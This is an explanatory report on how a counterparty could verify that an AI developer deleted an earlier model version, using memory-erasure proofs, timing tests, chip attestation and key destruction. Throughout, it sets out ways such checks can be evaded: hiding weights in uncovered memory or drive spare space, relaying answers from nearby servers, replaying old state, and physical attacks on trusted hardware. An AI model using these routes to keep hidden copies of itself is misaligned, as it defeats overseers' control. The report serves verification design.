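Here p₁ to p_d are the parents of node v. If v has no parents, its label is h(v). The seed determines which hash function h the machine has to use, so A cannot compute the labels before the test.

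For a small example, put eight nodes in a row and make each node a parent of the next. Nodes 1 to 4 are also parents of the nodes four places further on, so node 5 has nodes 4 and 1 as its parents. A's memory has room for four labels. A computes labels 1 to 4, stores them, and then replaces them one by one:

| New label | Computed from | Overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | labels 4 and 1 | label 1 |
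| 6 | labels 5 and 2 | label 2 |
| 7 | labels 6 and 3 | label 3 |
| 8 | labels 7 and 4 | label 4 |

A's memory now holds labels 5 to 8, which are the ones B may ask for. A needed almost no extra space to compute them, and Bursuc and colleagues call this property *in-place* labelling. The property matters because the fill cannot cover any memory the calculation needs.

Suppose A drops label 7 to keep something else in one of the four places. When B asks for label 7, A needs label 6, which it has, and label 3, which it overwrote. It has to compute four hashes: labels 1, 2 and 3 again, and then label 7. An honest machine would only have to read label 7 from memory.

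But A could choose more carefully and keep labels 4, 6 and 7 in the three remaining places. It could then rebuild label 8 with one hash and label 5 with two, and B would notice only if the deadline for answering was too short for two hashes. Whichever three labels A keeps, at least one of the four possible challenges takes two hashes or more. For a real test, B needs a much larger graph in which any choice of labels leaves A with thousands of hashes to compute.

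*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) uses graphs to construct functions that a machine cannot compute with less than a set amount of storage, but can compute with slightly more. B sends a short description of such a function, and a correct result shows that the machine used nearly all its memory. The proof treats the calculation as a game in which a pebble on a node stands for a label in memory. The player may place a pebble on a node only when all the node's parents have pebbles. The number of pebbles needed to finish the game is the number of labels the machine must hold at once.

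The drawback was that the time to compute the fill grew with the square of the memory. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduced this to slightly more than proportional to the memory, but with a weaker guarantee. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the paper's graph-based proof covers only 1/32 of the memory. On a one-terabyte machine that is about 31 gigabytes, so A would still have room for six checkpoints of 140 gigabytes. Karvelas and Kiayias also offered a protocol without graphs, but its proof assumes that the machine cannot compute the hash function while B is asking its questions. Bursuc and colleagues know of no way to enforce this.

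### Why missing labels take too long to rebuild

In the graph-based protocol of Bursuc and colleagues, A first computes and stores the labels without a tight deadline. B then asks for randomly chosen labels one at a time, and A must return each one almost immediately.

Let m be the number of labels that should fill the memory. The graph is *(m, γ)-depth-robust* if, whichever k labels A keeps, with k less than m, at least m − k of the labels that B may ask for lie at the end of a chain of γ or more nodes whose labels A doesn't have. A has to compute the labels in such a chain one after another, because each label goes into the next. In the eight-node example, m is 4 and γ is 2.

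If q is the number of hashes that A can compute in one round trip, between B sending a challenge and the deadline for the answer, the protocol needs

q < γ

*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's report on trying the method on AI servers, gives the example of a machine that computes 40.9 million hashes a second. It can do 40,900 in one millisecond, so a graph with γ = 65,536 is enough. But if A's processor were twice as fast as B believed, A could do 81,800 hashes in that time and rebuild missing labels. B therefore has to know a limit on A's speed as well as the size of A's memory.

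Bursuc and colleagues build a suitable graph by joining two copies of a smaller one with a *connector*, a network that can link any selection of its inputs to an equal number of its outputs along paths that share no nodes. Removing a few nodes cannot block all these paths, so some long chains always remain. If 2^n labels fill the memory, the graph has γ = 2^n and on the order of 2^n × n² nodes in total. An honest machine therefore computes many labels that it later overwrites.

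With such a graph, the probability that a cheating machine passes r rounds is at most

(M′/m)^r + 2^(−w)

where w is the length of a label in bits and M′ is the number of labels that would fit in the memory the machine has not set aside for hidden data. The first term is the sampling rule again, since M′/m is the share of labels that the machine could have kept. The second is negligible for labels of 256 bits. On the device with 100 kilobytes of memory, 112 rounds bring the chance of hiding 6 kilobytes down to one in a thousand.

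This bound assumes that the cheating machine never guesses. It may compress the labels or mix them together, but it hashes only correct labels and gives only correct answers. If the machine does guess, the proof has to count each label as slightly shorter than it is. For a machine that could compute 2,000 hashes in a round, each 256-bit label would count as about 233 bits. The 3,200 labels would then count as only 91 of the 100 kilobytes, so the proof could not rule out a machine that hid 6 kilobytes. This is a weakness in the proof, not a known attack. Longer labels would reduce it, and Bursuc and colleagues leave eliminating it to future work.

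### Timing instead of isolation

An accomplice with the missing labels could still answer B's challenges for A. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device was cut off during the test and suggested that B could enforce this by jamming its radio. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. Jamming also wouldn't stop a machine from communicating over a network cable.

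*Distance bounding* relies on the speed of light instead. B measures the time t between sending a challenge and receiving the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed is c, so whoever answered can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

If the round trip takes one microsecond, the machine that replied is within 150 metres. If it takes one millisecond, the machine is within 150 kilometres. If B stands next to A's machine and every accomplice is beyond the range for the measured time, the machine has no time to forward a challenge and wait for the answer.

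Trujillo-Rasua calls an accomplice of this kind a *distant attacker*. It can read, block and change any message, but it is at least a certain distance from B. Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol can work without some minimum distance, that is, if the accomplice may be right beside B. The same paper gave a protocol and a proof that it worked for any distance above zero, but the proof treated messages as abstract symbols and could not give the probability of cheating. Bursuc and colleagues later found an attack that this proof had not ruled out. The protocol moved the machine from one state to another after each challenge. In the attack, the machine saved space by deleting states that no later challenge could reach.

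Bursuc and colleagues' model allows the distant attacker unlimited memory and computing power. Between rounds, the attacker can communicate freely with A's machine and replace everything in the machine's memory. This gives it no advantage because B picks each label at random, so no new set of labels is more likely to contain the next one than the best set the machine could have kept from the start. The model only requires that the attacker not intervene between a challenge and its answer.

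The model leaves B to establish by other means that no accomplice is nearby. A computer in the next room could easily answer within a one-millisecond deadline. A shorter deadline would reduce the area B has to search, but an honest machine needs time to reply. B must also be sure which machine it is testing. The protocol uses no secret keys, since a compromised machine might reveal them, so Bursuc and colleagues suggest identifying the machine by sight.

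An accomplice outside the range can also keep the earlier version and send it back after the test. A sensor's owner doesn't mind if the malware's author still has a copy, because the owner only needs it gone from the sensor.

### A comparison on small devices

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven protocols on three small computer chips of the kind found in household devices. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. Each protocol erased a fixed part of the chip's memory, at most 2 kilobytes on two of the chips and 8 kilobytes on the third. Most protocols could use any of several hash functions, so Gil-Pons and colleagues tried six hash function implementations.

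The seven included a 2015 protocol by Karame and Li, meant to make Perito and Tsudik's method more efficient, and a faster graph-based protocol from the extended version of Bursuc and colleagues' paper. All the protocols by Bursuc and colleagues used 71 timed rounds, enough to guarantee the erasure of 90% of the memory with at most a one in a thousand chance of successful cheating. The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash function for each chip.

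| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Needs isolation | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | all | yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | all | yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | all | yes | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | yes | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | 90% | no | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
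| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | no | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, faster graph | 90% | no | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best in every case. Perito and Tsudik's was among the fastest on the first two chips, but it has only an informal proof. It was slow on the CC2652, as were the other protocols that send all the data used to fill the memory, because that chip used a more complex version of Bluetooth that delayed every message. The protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, but it did well because very small memories keep that time short. At 8 kilobytes, the protocol of Karvelas and Kiayias was already faster.

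The choice of hash function often mattered more than the choice of protocol. On the FR5994, computing the fill for the first graph protocol took 8.6 seconds with a function that used the chip's encryption hardware and 218.7 seconds with Ascon, which the US standards institute NIST had selected for small devices. A hash function's code also takes up memory that the fill can't cover. Blake3, the fastest software-only function, needed more than 20 kilobytes on every chip, several times the amount of memory the tests erased.

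Gil-Pons and colleagues measured performance and relied on earlier papers for the protocols' security, so their tests did not include a cheating device or a distant accomplice. Ordinary Bluetooth would probably be too slow for distance bounding, judging by the measured times. On the CC2652, the first graph protocol took 2.1 seconds to compute the fill and 6.6 seconds for the rest. Divided over 71 rounds, those 6.6 seconds come to about 93 milliseconds per round. If most of that was the round trip, a deadline long enough for an honest chip would also give an accomplice almost 14,000 kilometres away time to answer.

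Guaranteeing that 99% of the memory was erased, instead of 90%, would take even longer. The protocols of Bursuc and colleagues would need hundreds of timed rounds, which Gil-Pons and colleagues consider inefficient on such devices. A 140-gigabyte checkpoint is about 17 million times larger than the 8 kilobytes in their largest test, and engineers only began to try the graph-based method on AI servers in 2026.

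## Does proof of erasure work on the computers that run AI?

Engineers have used the graph-based method to erase nearly all the memory of a small computer. From tests on an AI server, they estimate that erasing a newer server would take under an hour, or more than a day if it has large disks. The method is not yet reliable against a prover with many connected machines, because some memory is always left unerased and a neighbouring machine can supply missing data within a few microseconds.

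An AI server has several kinds of memory, and the earlier version could be in any of them. The main processor, or CPU, uses ordinary RAM. The graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the AI computation and have their own *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). Solid-state drives keep their contents when the power is off. The chips also contain small caches, and the switches that connect the servers have memory too.

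### Amodo Design's tests

The engineering company Amodo Design ran the tests, which samdorey reported in 2026. The first obstacle was that the operating system controls where an ordinary program's data goes, and may move some of it to a drive when the RAM is full. A program could therefore appear to have filled the RAM when it had filled part of a drive instead. To get around this, Amodo's engineers built their erasure program into the core of the operating system, where it could reach the physical memory directly.

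The engineers began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with 2 gigabytes of RAM and an attached solid-state drive. They removed everything they could from its Linux operating system, including the display software. Their program erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the RAM and the whole drive. It was slow at first, but they sped it up by using several processor cores at once. The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite, because a mistake crashed the computer.

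Their next machine was a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. B could in principle send the server all the random data it needs, but samdorey estimates that sending 500 terabytes, enough for a whole rack of servers, would take two to three hours over a typical fast link. The engineers instead had the server compute the data from a short seed, using the graphs of Bursuc and colleagues.

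Most of the work in this method is hashing short inputs, so the engineers timed several hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes. BLAKE3 was the only practical choice for the GPU because it can divide its work among many small processors. On the CPU, SipHash and Dual-AES-PRF were faster. They chose BLAKE3 for the HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for the RAM and drives. Using two functions also makes it harder for A to cheat by having the GPU rebuild data missing from the RAM, or the other way round.

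Dual-AES-PRF is not a cryptographic hash function, and its use here needs more study. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes that A can get a label only by doing the full calculation. samdorey considers Dual-AES-PRF good enough for this. However, functions of its type are designed to look random to people who do not know the key, and A must know the key to compute the labels. Anyone with the key can also reverse AES, the encryption method Dual-AES-PRF is built from, so A might be able to recover a missing label from a later one. B would need a proof that A could not do this.

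### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

Amodo's first published analysis contained a mistake. It left out part of the rule that the fill may include only labels that take a long time to rebuild. The corrected analysis begins with a region of 130 GiB, or about 140 gigabytes, which is the size of the checkpoint in the earlier examples. (A GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) The region has room for 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. Counting the ones it later overwrites, the server has to compute 9.1 trillion labels. The CPU computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so the fill would take

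9.1 × 10^12 / (40.9 × 10^6) ≈ 222,000 seconds

or about 61 hours.

The engineers reduced this by dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own small graph. They assumed a deadline of one millisecond for each answer. For the RAM, the smallest graph that is secure at that deadline has 65,536 labels, so each chunk is 2 MiB and the 130 GiB region contains 66,560 chunks. For the GPU, they used chunks of 32,768 labels.

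Small graphs need less work per label. According to samdorey, the number of hashes per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. The full region holds about 2^32 labels and a chunk holds 2^16, so chunking cuts the work per label to about (16/32)², or a quarter, which would reduce 61 hours to about 15. The server can also work on many chunks at once, and in the tests it used 32 processor threads.

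The engineers scaled their results up to the memory of a GB200 compute tray, one of the units in a newer Nvidia rack. They estimate that filling its RAM and HBM would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

Drives are much slower. The engineers filled a one-terabyte drive whose advertised write speed was 4,000 megabytes a second. It reached that speed at first, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second, probably because it had filled the small, fast part that drives use for new data. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this, but the engineers had not yet tried it.

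| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RAM erased on the Raspberry Pi | over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | measured |
| Hashing speed of the server's CPU | 40.9 million a second | measured |
| Deadline for each answer | 1 millisecond | assumed |
| Time to fill 130 GiB with one graph | about 61 hours | calculated from the measured speed |
| Time to fill a GB200 tray without drives | 43 minutes | scaled up from the H200 server |
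| Time to fill a 1 TB drive | about 1 hour 35 minutes | measured |
| Time to fill 15 TB of drives | over 24 hours | scaled up from one drive |
| Memory that the wipe cannot cover | under 1 GiB | expected |

These times cover filling the memory but not B's challenges. samdorey also does not describe any test in which a machine tried to hide something.

Because B needs only one successful wipe, A could avoid the problem of slow drives by destroying them in front of B's inspectors and installing new ones. The inspectors could also clear the RAM and HBM by cutting the power to every machine at once, as long as none had a hidden battery. Both methods require B to have people on site, whereas B can check a fill by exchanging messages with the machine.

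### How complete the wipe has to be

The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates how much memory a wipe can afford to miss. It considers a government that wants to stop a company from secretly keeping a model on its servers. In its example, the company could hide a model of 1 gigabyte among 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each:

1 / (100 × 192) = 1/19,200 ≈ 0.005%

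The wipe has to cover more than 99.99% of the memory to leave no room for the model. The post calls this "maybe impractical", since the government may not know exactly what hardware the company has or how much memory the chips' built-in software uses. A later edit gives a more optimistic assessment of some of the post's other methods, including one that checks whether declared work accounts for the memory in use.

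The post's plan also requires a wipe every few minutes, because the company could gradually load a new secret model after each one. A 43-minute wipe would be too slow for that plan, but fast enough for a single deal between A and B.

B also has to make enough challenges to notice a file this small. By the sampling rule for random challenges, B needs about 57,500 challenges to detect a missing 1/19,200 of the fill with 95% confidence, or about 132,600 for 99.9%. At one millisecond per challenge, the 95% test takes just under a minute. To detect the full 140-gigabyte checkpoint on the same GPUs, B would need only about 410 challenges. A small file is harder to find when the test includes the drives. In a rack with 500 terabytes of storage, a 1-gigabyte file takes up one part in 500,000, so B would need about 1.5 million challenges, or 25 minutes.

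B takes longer to compute the correct answers than to ask for them. It has to compute every chunk it asks about, and 57,500 random challenges would fall in almost as many different chunks. At Amodo's measured speed, a chunk of 65,536 labels takes roughly 0.8 seconds, so B would need about 13 hours of computing. B could divide this work among many processors and do it before the test.

### Memory that the wipe cannot cover

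B's challenges reveal nothing about memory outside the fill, no matter how many B makes. That memory holds the wiping program, the parts of the operating system it needs and the software that controls the GPUs. samdorey expects all this to take less than 1 GiB, but the engineers still have to build a small enough version of Linux that includes the GPU software.

Whether 1 GiB is small enough depends on how many GPUs share it. If 100 GPUs leave 1 GiB uncovered in total, that is 0.0056% of their memory, almost exactly the post's limit. But a GB200 tray has only four GPUs, and if each tray leaves 1 GiB uncovered, 100 GPUs leave 25 GiB, about 27 times the limit. That is enough to store about 3 bits for each of 70 billion weights. The original checkpoint uses 16 bits per weight, but Sulimany and colleagues note that the most heavily compressed networks need only 1. The wiping software needs some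 of this space, but A might be able to fit a compressed copy of the earlier version in the rest.

A percentage can also be misleading, because the total uncovered memory grows with the number of machines while the earlier version stays the same size. With 1 GiB uncovered on each tray, 131 trays can together hold the full 140-gigabyte checkpoint uncompressed. B therefore has to add up the uncovered memory on all of A's machines and compare the total with the smallest file that could restore the earlier version, which could be a file of differences much smaller than a checkpoint.

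Drives may hide much more than 1 GiB. Manufacturers build them with spare memory, beyond the capacity they report, to replace parts that wear out. In a system with 15 terabytes, 5% spare memory would be 750 gigabytes, enough for five checkpoints. An ordinary program cannot write to this spare memory, but A might be able to change the drive's built-in software to allow it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists cheating with such leftover storage as an open question.

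B may also find it hard to learn how much memory the chips reserve for internal use. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how outside researchers had to piece together how Nvidia's system for protecting data on its GPUs works, because the company had published few detailed specifications. Amodo's engineers also do not yet know how to wipe the memory in network switches.

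### Why every machine has to be full at the same time

Suppose A has two servers and B wipes them one after the other. A keeps the earlier version on the second server while B tests the first. Once the first passes, A copies the earlier version back to it, and B tests the second. Both servers pass, and A still has the earlier version. samdorey points out that A could do the same with two drives in one server. B therefore has to keep all of A's declared machines full until it has tested every one.

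As with small devices, a machine outside the test could store the missing labels and supply them when B asked. Data centres are good at this because their servers use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), which lets one computer read another's memory without involving the other's processor. Cankaya gives these approximate delays:

| Where the data is | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| RAM in the same server | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
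| RAM in another server, through RDMA | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| One of the fastest solid-state drives | 3 to 6 microseconds |

The one-millisecond deadline in Amodo's analysis is long enough for at least 500 fetches from another server.

To detect a fetch from another server's RAM, B would need a deadline of about a microsecond and a timing device right beside the server being tested. Cankaya thinks this could work. If messages bypass the normal operating system, the server's network card makes reply times vary by only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. A remote fetch takes about ten times as long as that variation, so it should be noticeable. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing replies over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Installing a timing device for every server would also be expensive.

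A deadline cannot solve the problem for drives. According to Cankaya's figures, RAM in another server responds faster than a drive in the same server, so any deadline the local drive could meet would also give A time to fetch the data from another server's RAM. B would have to make sure the servers were physically disconnected from every machine outside the test. A controls the building, so B would need inspectors or equipment there to check the cables.

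### Timing tests with a closer clock

Researchers have detected very small changes in a machine's activity when the clock is close to the memory. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) tested a small computer with an ARM processor, cabled to a separate chip that timed its answers. Their method checks that the memory holds agreed contents, which could be a known-good copy of the software instead of random data. The computer calculates a result from all 192 kilobytes of its fastest memory, reading it in an unpredictable order 500 times. Malware would have to keep moving out of the way into slower memory and back.

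An honest run took 9.59 seconds and typically varied by less than 0.2 milliseconds. Doku and Dinda simulated the smallest possible cheat, which moved a single word of data in and out on each pass. This added about 4 milliseconds if the word went to ordinary RAM and about 1 millisecond if it went to the fastest alternative. They ran each version 50 times, and all three statistical tests caught every cheating run. But one test wrongly flagged 9% of honest runs when they set it to detect the faster cheat.

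A single pass over the computer's full 4 gigabytes of RAM took about 28 minutes. At that speed, one processor core would need about 15 hours to check 130 GiB. In the 28-minute test, reading and writing 512 bytes on a storage card added more than three seconds, over 200 times the normal variation. One of the two statistical comparisons still did not reach the usual threshold for significance, which suggests that Doku and Dinda made only a few runs.

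The method works only if A has not altered the hardware, the processor runs at a fixed speed and no other device can write to the memory during the test. Doku and Dinda expect particular trouble with x86 processors, the type in Amodo's H200 server. These processors have built-in software that can interrupt any program and that outsiders generally cannot inspect.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) used timing to check that a program on a GPU was running unaltered. A protected area of the server's CPU sent challenges to an Nvidia A100, which had to use almost all of its processing power to calculate a checksum over the program. The calculation took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the limit was 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that did nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest of these runs exceeded the limit.

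The checksum covered only 524,288 bytes, a tiny part of the GPU's memory, so it could not show that the GPU held nothing else. The method also depends on trusting the GPU and the software that controls it. Ivanov and colleagues recognise that another GPU might calculate the answer, so they suggest checking the most powerful GPU in a server first and setting a time limit tight enough to reveal the delay of reaching another server. But in their test the limit was about 2 milliseconds above the average. If Cankaya's figures are right, an identical GPU elsewhere in the same data centre could have answered in time.

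A newer experiment used much more of a GPU's memory. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, put 60 gigabytes of random data on an Nvidia H100 and asked for a calculation on it at unpredictable moments. When the data was in the server's ordinary RAM instead of the GPU's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a language model with 72 billion weights on the GPU caused the same delay, because the model pushed part of the random data out of the GPU's memory.

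This could help B notice a large model running on a GPU that was supposed to be full. But Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss cheating or wrongly report it, and they do not claim that it is a cryptographic proof. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the random data left about 20 gigabytes uncovered. Their method also allows another GPU of the same type to answer the challenge, so A could keep the earlier version on one GPU while a second GPU did the calculation for it.

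## How can a counterparty check which weights are running?

B can request a signed report from A's chips of the software and weights loaded on them, or it can record what goes in and out of A's machines and recompute a random sample with the agreed weights. The signed reports are reliable only if A cannot tamper with the chips, and since 2025 researchers have defeated this protection on current servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Recomputing doesn't require such chips, but B has to monitor every cable that leaves the building. Both methods identify the weights in use but can't show that A has no other copy. However, if trusted chips have protected the weights ever since training, destroying one key can make every copy unreadable.

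### How a chip reports what it has loaded

*Remote attestation* lets a chip give somebody elsewhere a signed statement about the software and data loaded on it. It needs *trusted hardware*, meaning a chip built to protect its keys and report truthfully even against its owner. Between A and B, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key should never leave the chip.
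2. When A's machine starts a program, the chip computes a hash of the program, called the *measurement*. The program then computes a hash of the weights as it loads them.
3. B sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and B's random number.
5. B uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the two hashes with those of the agreed program and the successor. The random number shows that A isn't reusing an old report.

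B also has to read the program's source code to learn what the program does, and build its own copy to learn what the measurement should be. If the program has a flaw that lets A swap the weights after loading, the report will be accurate but won't protect B.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a *confidential computing* mode since the H100. According to Lenovo's set-up guide, this mode relies on a protection feature in the server's CPU, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These features create a *confidential virtual machine*, a part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs. The GPU starts in a protected state and releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. The hardware also encrypts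 the links between the CPU and the GPUs, so the owner should not be able to read the weights while they are in use.

B would receive a report from the CPU containing the measurement of the virtual machine at launch, and a report from the GPU confirming that the GPU is in confidential mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs on large groups of servers, combines the two reports so that a customer can check them together.

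Neither report covers the weights automatically. The launch measurement covers the software the virtual machine starts with, but the machine usually loads a 140-gigabyte weights file later, from a drive, so the measured program has to hash the file and add the result to the CPU's report. Intel's and AMD's reports each have a 64-byte field for data the program chooses, which is just enough for a 256-bit hash and a 256-bit random number.

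The GPU's protection is also only as good as the CPU's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. If A broke into the virtual machine, it could also control what the GPU did.

### What a report leaves out

A valid report shows that a genuine machine is running the successor, but B also needs to know that this machine is the one controlling A's factories. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on connections that use attestation, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker could let a customer check a legitimate server and then divert the customer's data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected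 real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

A owns all the machines, so it wouldn't have to divert anyone's connection. It could run the successor on one server to answer B's requests and the earlier version on another to operate the factories. B could ask that the attested program create its own signing key in protected memory, and that the factories accept only orders signed with that key. But A also owns the computers that control the factories, so B would have to check those too.

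An AI's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that an AI agent can pass hardware attestation and then acquire new tools without anybody noticing. It proposes a certificate that covers the model and a hash of the full list of its tools. If the list changes, the agent loses its access until a person or organisation approves the change. The hash leaves out the agent's memories and its users' instructions because these change constantly, so B would have to consider whether A could use memories or instructions to bring back its old goals. A correct hash also would not reveal a hidden override in the weights.

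### Stopping a chip from loading an old state

A trusted chip can encrypt a saved file so that only the same chip, running the same program, can read it. This alone does not stop A from going back to its earlier version. A could copy the encrypted file, let the machine make the promised change, then restore the old file and restart. The chip would decrypt the old file, and nothing in the file would show that it was out of date.

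A *monotonic counter*, a number stored in the chip that can go up but never down, prevents this. Suppose the program saved the earlier version along with the counter's value at the time, 41. When the successor replaces that version, the program raises the counter to 42 and saves 42 with the successor. If A puts the old file back, the program finds 41 in the file and 42 in the chip, and does not load it. Manufacturers use similar counters to stop owners from reinstalling old versions of a chip's built-in software that have known flaws.

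A might try to load the old file with a different program that ignores the counter. To prevent this, the chip can derive the decryption key from the program's measurement, so a different program gets a different key and cannot read the file. But the counter has no effect on an unencrypted copy, which A could load on any other machine.

Counters protect saved files, but the server's working memory has a similar weakness. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt memory but do not guarantee *freshness*, so the CPU cannot confirm that what it reads back is the latest version. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that they leave out this guarantee because they have to cover so much memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) assumes that the hardware detects any replay of old memory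 contents. A month later, the DDRop researchers showed that someone with physical access could make a server use old data without the CPU detecting it.

### Deleting weights by destroying a key

If the weights exist only in encrypted form, destroying the key has the same effect as destroying every copy, including copies on drives that B doesn't know about. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so B has to account for an object over four billion times smaller than a 140-gigabyte checkpoint. If the key has never left one chip, B also knows where to look.

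Darwish, Markatou and Smaragdakis (2025), in *Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion*, apply this method to data that several organisations share, such as hospital records. The keys stay in *hardware security modules*, devices built to create and use keys without releasing them. The organisations can work on the data only inside protected memory. If a cloud company secretly keeps a copy, it is useless without the key in the module.

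Their system assumes that both the hardware manufacturers and the data's owner are trustworthy. The owner has the data in readable form before encrypting and sharing it. In A's case, the owner is the party that B suspects. As with the quantum schemes, encrypting the earlier version after ordinary training would not affect a copy that A had already saved.

The protection therefore has to begin before the earlier version exists:

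1. Before training starts, B or somebody it trusts checks reports from the machines that A will use. The trusted hardware creates an encryption key that it will not release.
2. The training program handles readable weights only in protected memory, and encrypts every checkpoint before saving it.
3. When A is ready to make the promised change, the program produces the successor and encrypts it with a new key.
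4. The hardware destroys the old key and signs a report of what it has done.

Even if A had thousands of encrypted checkpoints in rented lockers, they would all be unreadable after the fourth step. But A would have had to start collecting the reports before it had any deal to make, perhaps before it knew that B existed. A would also normally store the key in more than one module, to avoid losing a valuable model to a single fault, and every one of those modules would have to destroy the key.

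Files made from the earlier version need the same protection. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents' notes about their users. An agent may copy a user's door code from a message into a summary, and later from the summary into a profile, so deleting the message leaves the code in two other places. The paper's system, Linera, derives each note's key from the keys of everything the AI had in view when it wrote the note. Destroying the message's key therefore makes the summary and the profile unreadable too.

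Ameur and colleagues tested Linera against an attacker who later obtained every file and all the remaining keys. After ordinary deletion of the notes, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each note its own key reduced this only to 67, because the secrets survived in notes written from the deleted ones. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. But Linera also destroyed much that it hadn't been asked to forget. When the AI wrote summaries of whole conversations, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes made from them.

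Applied strictly, the same rule would also destroy A's successor, because A makes it from the earlier version. To prevent this, A would have to give the successor an independent key first, and B would have to check that A had not exempted any other file in the same way. Ameur and colleagues also note that no storage system can reach information that somebody copied out before the request to forget.

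### Making a chip's deletion checkable

B still has to find out whether the chip has destroyed the key. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, observe that ordinary deletion programs return a single bit, meaning success or failure, which the user cannot check. The problem is worse when the program is inside a security chip and the user cannot read its code.

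Their Secure Storage and Erasure protocol aims to let users "trust but verify" the chip. It combines a method of encryption with a digital signature and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The proof they use, known as Chaum-Pedersen, concerns two public numbers, g and h. The chip publishes

X = g^x and Y = h^x

and proves that it used the same secret x in both, without revealing x. If X is the chip's public key and Y is the number from which it derived the key for a file, the proof shows that the file's encryption really depends on the secret that the chip is supposed to delete. Without such a proof, a badly made chip could encrypt the file with a different key that its manufacturer also knew.

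The signature makes the chip's statement of deletion permanent. If the secret turned up later, anyone could compare it with the signed statement and see that the chip hadn't deleted it. This gives the manufacturer a reason to build the chip properly, but it doesn't prove that the secret is gone, because a chip that had kept the secret could sign the same statement. The second-copy argument therefore applies to keys as much as to weights, and B still has to rely on the chip's design to ensure that the secret could not have been copied elsewhere.

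### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

Manufacturers designed these systems mainly to protect customers from a cloud company's software and staff. A is in a stronger position than most attackers because it owns the servers and can open them at any time. In 2025 and 2026, several teams showed how much an attacker could do with physical access and a small device attached to a server's memory.

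| Attack | Made public | Protection it defeated | Cost or access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's GPU attestation, on servers with current DDR5 memory | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | under $200 |
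| Fabricked | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the server's software, no physical access |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warned that an attack would leave no trace, so B could not rely on inspecting the servers afterwards. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked Intel's SGX on older servers with WireTap, then extended the work to current servers with TEE.fail. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

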